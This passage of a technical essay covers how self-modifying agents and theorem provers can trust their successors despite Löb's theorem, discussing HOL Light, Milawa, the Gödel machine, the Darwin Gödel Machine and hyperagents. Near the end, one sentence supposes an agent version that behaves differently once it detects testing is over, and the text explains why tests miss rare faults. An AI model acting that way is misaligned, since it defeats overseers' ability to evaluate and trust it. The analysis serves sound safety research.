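3. This is at most the highest V(a, b) for any a and b, since f is one of the responses that b can stand for.
4. This is at most the value of the best a tonight, given that tomorrow the agent does its half of the best pair, whatever that is. (Faith in Joint Argmax)
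5. This equals the value of the best a tonight, given that tomorrow the agent does whatever looks best on its own. (Action Coordination)
6. This equals the value of the best a tonight, with nothing said about tomorrow. (Knowledge of Decision Procedure)

So no self-modification is worth more than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. The agent trusts its later self because it knows how that self will decide, and it never has to predict the action that self will take.

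The two-button example shows why the theorem needs Action Coordination. Red looks best when the second choice is considered alone, but the best pair of choices is green and green. An agent that could press green and also modify itself to choose green the second time would expect $10, so it would do so.

The authors criticize Faith in Joint Argmax most. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent needn't know its future action, but it must either estimate the action's value as accurately as if it knew the action, or overestimate it.

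An agent with limited knowledge of its own calculations can easily fail to trust its decision rule. Suppose it initially values box A at 6 and box B at 5, but thinks the rule has only a 70 per cent chance of picking A. If learning the rule's choice would tell the agent nothing about the boxes' values, it values "whichever box the rule picks" at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. Wiring itself to open box A is worth 6, so it does that. It has weakened itself by replacing its future reasoning with a fixed answer, because it undervalued a calculation it hadn't finished.

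The other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to provers. Exchanging PA+1 for PA could change the agent's responses to infinitely many observations, but the theorem covers only acts that change its response to one. The authors expect that they can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences. Fine-Grained Fairness also excludes the energy that Christiano's AI would save by switching to the random evaluator. If thinking uses resources, one agent can do better than another that behaves the same way, and it may be sensible to use a reasoner that needs fewer resources.

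The proof also needs a prior that can describe its own expectations. Demski and his co-authors suggest using the 2013 probabilistic logic, but note that it isn't computationally feasible. The logic may also not fit the proof exactly, because Knowledge of Decision Procedure refers to an exact maximum. If two actions are equally good, a system that knows its own values only to within a margin may be unable to tell which one it will choose.

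### An updateless agent that has to compute

A proposed next step is to prove a more realistic theorem, starting from logical induction. But a UDT agent judges its actions by its prior, which here would be the logical inductor's earliest prices, and those can be almost anything. If PA+1 happened to be worthless at those prices, an agent that kept to them might weaken itself even after long experience had raised its confidence in PA+1.

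One aim is for the agent to use what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. An example is counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias. The agent first watches some practice tosses, which suggest that heads has probability h. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after these same tosses, paying is worthwhile when 100(1 − h) > 10h, which means h < 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore what it saw and pay, because the coin is fair on average. In both versions, a UDT agent updates on the practice tosses exactly when the predictor does.

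To carry this over to calculation, the agent needs a counterpart to an observation. The natural choice is its complete list of current probabilities, but a sentence containing the whole list is longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor assigns that sentence no probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its probabilities to such sentences. The authors conjecture that UDT 1.0 would work in this setting under some further conditions, such as requiring the expected value of the sum of two quantities to equal the sum of their expected values, but they have not yet proved a tiling theorem for it.

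## Replacing the prover in a working system

People who build provers also want to know that a prover is sound before they rely on it or replace a slower one with it. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what their provers can prove too, but builders have found several ways to rely on and replace provers despite those limits.

### HOL Light and its missing axiom

HOL Light is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create theorems, so a mistake elsewhere in the program can't produce a false one. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to verify the kernel, and he used HOL Light to do it because he knew it best. The program's logic, HOL, can't prove its own consistency, so he proved two nearby results:

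- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom about sets proves that full HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity is the assumption that there are infinitely many basic objects, called individuals. Without it, we can suppose that there is just one individual, along with the two truth values. HOL builds all its other types from functions between existing types, so they are finite too. For example, there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those 4 to the truth values. All of these types fit inside the whole numbers, which full HOL can describe.

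With the axiom, there are at least as many individuals as whole numbers. HOL also has types for sets of individuals, sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last, but it can't prove that any one set is big enough to hold them all. The extra axiom provides such a set, and ordinary set theory proves that it exists.

An agent that insisted on a soundness proof might now switch to HOL without infinity, and could then no longer prove that there are infinitely many of anything. Harrison instead treats the proof about the weaker logic as evidence about the code, which is almost the same for both logics. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables. Suppose a function takes a truth value x and returns a different variable, also called x, whose type is still open. If we fill in "truth value" for the open type, a program that fails to rename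 one of the variables treats them as the same, and a function that ignored its input now returns it. Bugs like this lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so a consistency proof for the weaker version rules them out for the full version too.

The proof may have gone through only because of a bug in HOL Light. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody has seen elsewhere would first appear in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but very different code. More seriously, he verified a model of the kernel that leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types. One of the past errors he lists was in the rule for defining constants, so this proof wouldn't have caught it.

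Later work came closer to verifying the program that actually runs. Myreen, Owens and Kumar produced verified implementations of each of HOL Light's kernel functions, and Kumar (2016) presented a verified kernel for HOL that runs on a verified implementation of its programming language.

### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa, a prover that Jared Davis developed for his doctorate, can replace its own proof checker while it runs. It starts with the Level 1 checker, which accepts only proofs written out in the most elementary steps. These proofs soon become too long to store, so Milawa has a "switch" command that installs a checker that accepts larger steps. As Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain, the user must first prove the new checker's fidelity claim:

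**If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that the Level 1 checker accepts.**

For example, the Level 2 checker can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. At Level 1, we have to write "not A, or A" and combine it with "A or B" by a rule called cut. Davis wrote a function that adds these lines to any proof of "A or B", and proved that the Level 1 checker always accepts the result. Level 2 has 26 new rules of this kind. The proof of Level 2's fidelity claim is 1.7 gigabytes because it can use only Level 1 steps.

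Milawa goes through eleven levels, and the last can apply whole sequences of proof-finding methods as a single step. Davis and Myreen had Milawa build the same moderately difficult proof at each level:

| Level | Size of the proof (millions of Lisp pairs) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed after using more than 25 GB | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 6 | 426 | 46 minutes |
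| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

Löb's theorem doesn't block the fidelity claim, because the claim compares two checkers and doesn't involve truth. Let □φ mean "Level 1 proves φ" and □′φ mean "the new checker accepts a proof of φ". The fidelity claim is □′φ → □φ, while the parent in the register problem needed □′φ → φ. If the new checker is a copy of Level 1, the fidelity claim becomes □φ → □φ, which is trivial. The parent's requirement becomes □φ → φ, the soundness schema, which a consistent theory can't prove for itself.

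The kernel adds φ itself to its list of theorems, so it still has to get from □φ to φ. The kernel's code takes this step, so the logic doesn't have to justify it. The step follows the rule described earlier, which lets an agent conclude φ once its theory proves that φ is provable. Milawa also doesn't build up layers of "provably provable", the way Weaver's agents did with assertibility, because each fidelity claim refers directly to Level 1, whichever checker is in use when the user proves it.

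The fidelity claim protects only against a checker that accepts too much. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe but useless. The kernel could then never accept the fidelity claim of a better checker. A designer who gave an agent Milawa's rule would therefore need another way to stop the agent from weakening itself.

### What Milawa takes on trust

Milawa's logic has to be sound, not just consistent. Suppose the kernel used our earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, PA plus "PA is inconsistent". That theory proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that every formula has a Level 1 proof. Every checker would then pass the fidelity test, including one that accepts 0 = 1.

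Assurance that the logic is sound has to come from outside the system. Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, leaves this to ordinary human review, arguing that the Level 1 checker is simple enough for people to examine. Once we trust Level 1, we don't need to see the long proofs that the higher levels avoid. Moore writes in *Milawa* that Davis proves such a proof exists and doesn't have to generate it.

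Davis and Myreen later replaced much of the human review with a proof in HOL4, another prover in the HOL family. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, even after a switch. They also verified the system that runs the kernel, down to its machine code. This verification matters because a fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, while the kernel runs a program that is supposed to compute it.

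The result still depends on HOL4, on a model of the processor, on the hardware and on a small amount of unverified C code. An agent could use the same method to move to faster and faster checkers for one theory, as long as its designer had good reasons to trust that theory.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, has one part that acts in its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the rewards it should collect. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that rewriting now has a higher expected reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call such designs impractical in real-world settings.

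The machine compares switching to the new program with searching further so that it doesn't settle for a small improvement when it would soon have found a larger one. But further search may lead to more rewrites, and so may the new program if it keeps the searcher. The machine therefore has to reason about the results of proofs it hasn't found yet, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

Suppose the machine will run for 100 days. It now earns $1 a day, no program can earn more than $3 a day, and a rewrite takes effect the day after the machine finds the proof for it. The machine is considering an upgrade that earns $2 a day and keeps the searcher.

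1. The upgrade earns $2 on the first day.
2. On later days it earns at least $2 unless the searcher installs something worse.
3. The searcher installs a program only after proving that it is better. To conclude that the program really is better, the machine needs an instance of its own soundness schema.
4. Without that instance, it can guarantee only the first $2.
5. Continuing with the old program could earn up to 1 + 99 × 3 = $298, so the machine can't prove that the upgrade is better.

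As in the register problem, the machine could avoid this by simulating the whole search in advance, but that would take about as long as the search itself.

The later rewards need not cancel out, even though the same searcher runs in both cases. They would cancel if it made the same rewrites at the same times. But after the upgrade, a rewrite has to beat a program that earns $2, so the searcher looks for proofs of different statements and may make different rewrites or make them at different times.

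The machine can still approve some rewrites despite this obstacle. It can approve a program that earns $3 a day and has no searcher, since $300 is more than $298. It loses nothing by dropping the searcher, because no program can earn more than $3 a day. It can't approve a program that earns $2 a day without a searcher, because $200 is less than $298.

If its axioms are sound, the machine will therefore never weaken itself at a loss. It has the same protection and the same drawback as the earlier agent whose fallback was to keep running. It stays at $1 a day until it finds something it can prove is better, even though an engineer who trusted its axioms would install the $2 upgrade immediately.

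### Accepting changes on test results

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) drops the requirement for proof. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent writes modified versions of itself, which the system tests on programming tasks and stores in an archive. Versions from the archive then become parents of further versions. The system does not modify the step that analyzes past results and writes the instructions for the next change.

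Zhang and colleagues make this step editable too. Their hyperagents combine a part that solves tasks and a part that writes modifications in a single program, which can change both parts. The underlying language model and the tests stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

Both systems improved on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 training tasks and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set, most of which it hadn't seen during training. Hyperagents went from 14.0 to 34.0 per cent on the training tasks and from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full set. Zhang and colleagues also tested hyperagents on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing the rewards that train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks held back for testing.

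| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifying part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the later gain came from fixing the format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system isn't statistically significant. But hyperagents did significantly better than the two versions in the last rows, so both the editable modifying part and the archive seem to matter.

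Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the system scores each new version and doesn't need to prove that it will always do well. If a modification makes the agent worse, the researchers lose some computing time, and the better versions are still in the archive. This works for experiments in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. It would be a poor way to choose a successor for the register problem if the first wrong pair cost $1,000.

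Tests can measure some later behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They froze the hyperagents' modifying parts and gave them 50 attempts to improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain from the original modifying part was zero. Modifying parts from earlier hyperagent runs produced substantial gains, although they had trained on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards.

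Rare faults are much harder to detect. Suppose a new version does something disastrous on one task in a thousand. It has about a 94 per cent chance of passing 60 tests without a disaster. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, we would need about 3,000 tests without a disaster, and the later tasks would have to resemble the test tasks. A version that behaves differently once it detects that testing is over could pass any number of tests.

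The risk also adds up over many changes. If an agent makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious fault, we should expect about a thousand such faults. This is a good reason to want proofs for at least some changes, even if the agent finds the changes by trial and error.

### Modifications that carry proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes combining free search with strict checking. Anyone or anything, including a language model, may propose a modification, but the proposal must come with evidence, such as a proof. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the evidence and admits or rejects the modification. The proposer can be as unreliable as the suggester in the register problem, because only the gate has to work correctly.

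Amin's example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules can change while it runs. In its notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. One modification lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The modification comes with a proof that it only extends the old behaviour, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies the proof, and the gate admits the modification. Another proposed modification would double every numerical result. This would change existing behaviour, so no such proof exists and the gate rejects it.

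Like Milawa's fidelity claim, this requirement compares the new system with the old one, so nobody has to prove that Lean is sound. Amin also allows the gate to change, but only if the change passes a gate one level up.

If the upper gate requires a proof that the new gate admits only what the old one would have, the new gate can be faster or stricter but not more permissive. A more permissive gate could instead be justified by a proof that everything it admits because of a Lean proof is correct, but then the upper gate would need a theory that can prove Lean's logic sound, which Lean's own logic can't do. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated changes as an open question.

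### Whether a fixed checker is enough

A programmer might conclude that the Löbian obstacle hardly matters in practice, because we could give the agent a fixed checker that neither it nor its successors may alter, and require every modification to pass it. The checker could even be a program analyser with limited methods, which takes a program and a required property and returns "yes" with a proof, "no" with a counterexample, or "unsure".

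An agent that gets the answer "unsure" can try a different modification. Because it writes its own modifications, it can write them in a form that is easy to check. For example, one kind of analyser tracks the type of every value a program stores and confirms that each instruction receives the type it requires. This analyser can examine its own code like any other program, without assuming that its own proofs are sound.

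This is a strong objection, and Milawa shows that a prover can become much faster under a fixed standard. The chain of successors never has to end, because every new version must meet the same standard. The designer has to trust that standard once, and can do so for reasons that the agent couldn't prove.

But an agent that keeps the original analyser also keeps the standards of proof its designer chose. A type-tracking analyser works because a person worked out which facts to track. It can't verify a successor whose safety depends on a different kind of argument, or establish much about programs that the successor will write years later with methods nobody has thought of yet. If every such program has to pass the original analyser, the agent can use only those the analyser can verify.

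A general proof checker can handle far more arguments, but its theory is still fixed. Suppose we want Milawa to accept the consistency of its own logic as a new axiom. If the logic is sound, the axiom is true, but Level 1 can't prove it. A checker that accepted the axiom would violate the fidelity claim, so a sound kernel would never install that checker. Harrison could add his axiom about sets because he had grounds for it outside HOL.

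The loss may be small if the designer starts with a theory as strong as ZFC, since few engineering problems need more. A new kind of evidence would probably matter more to the agent than a new axiom. For example, the agent might discover that certain statistical tests predict very well whether a bridge will hold. But a Level 1 proof can't establish a conclusion that is only very probable, so the agent couldn't install a checker that accepts such conclusions.

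People do change their standards in this way. When Harrison wrote, researchers in formal verification generally agreed that computers should at least check correctness proofs, but this was still controversial in pure mathematics. An agent with a fixed checker would have to leave such changes to its designers.
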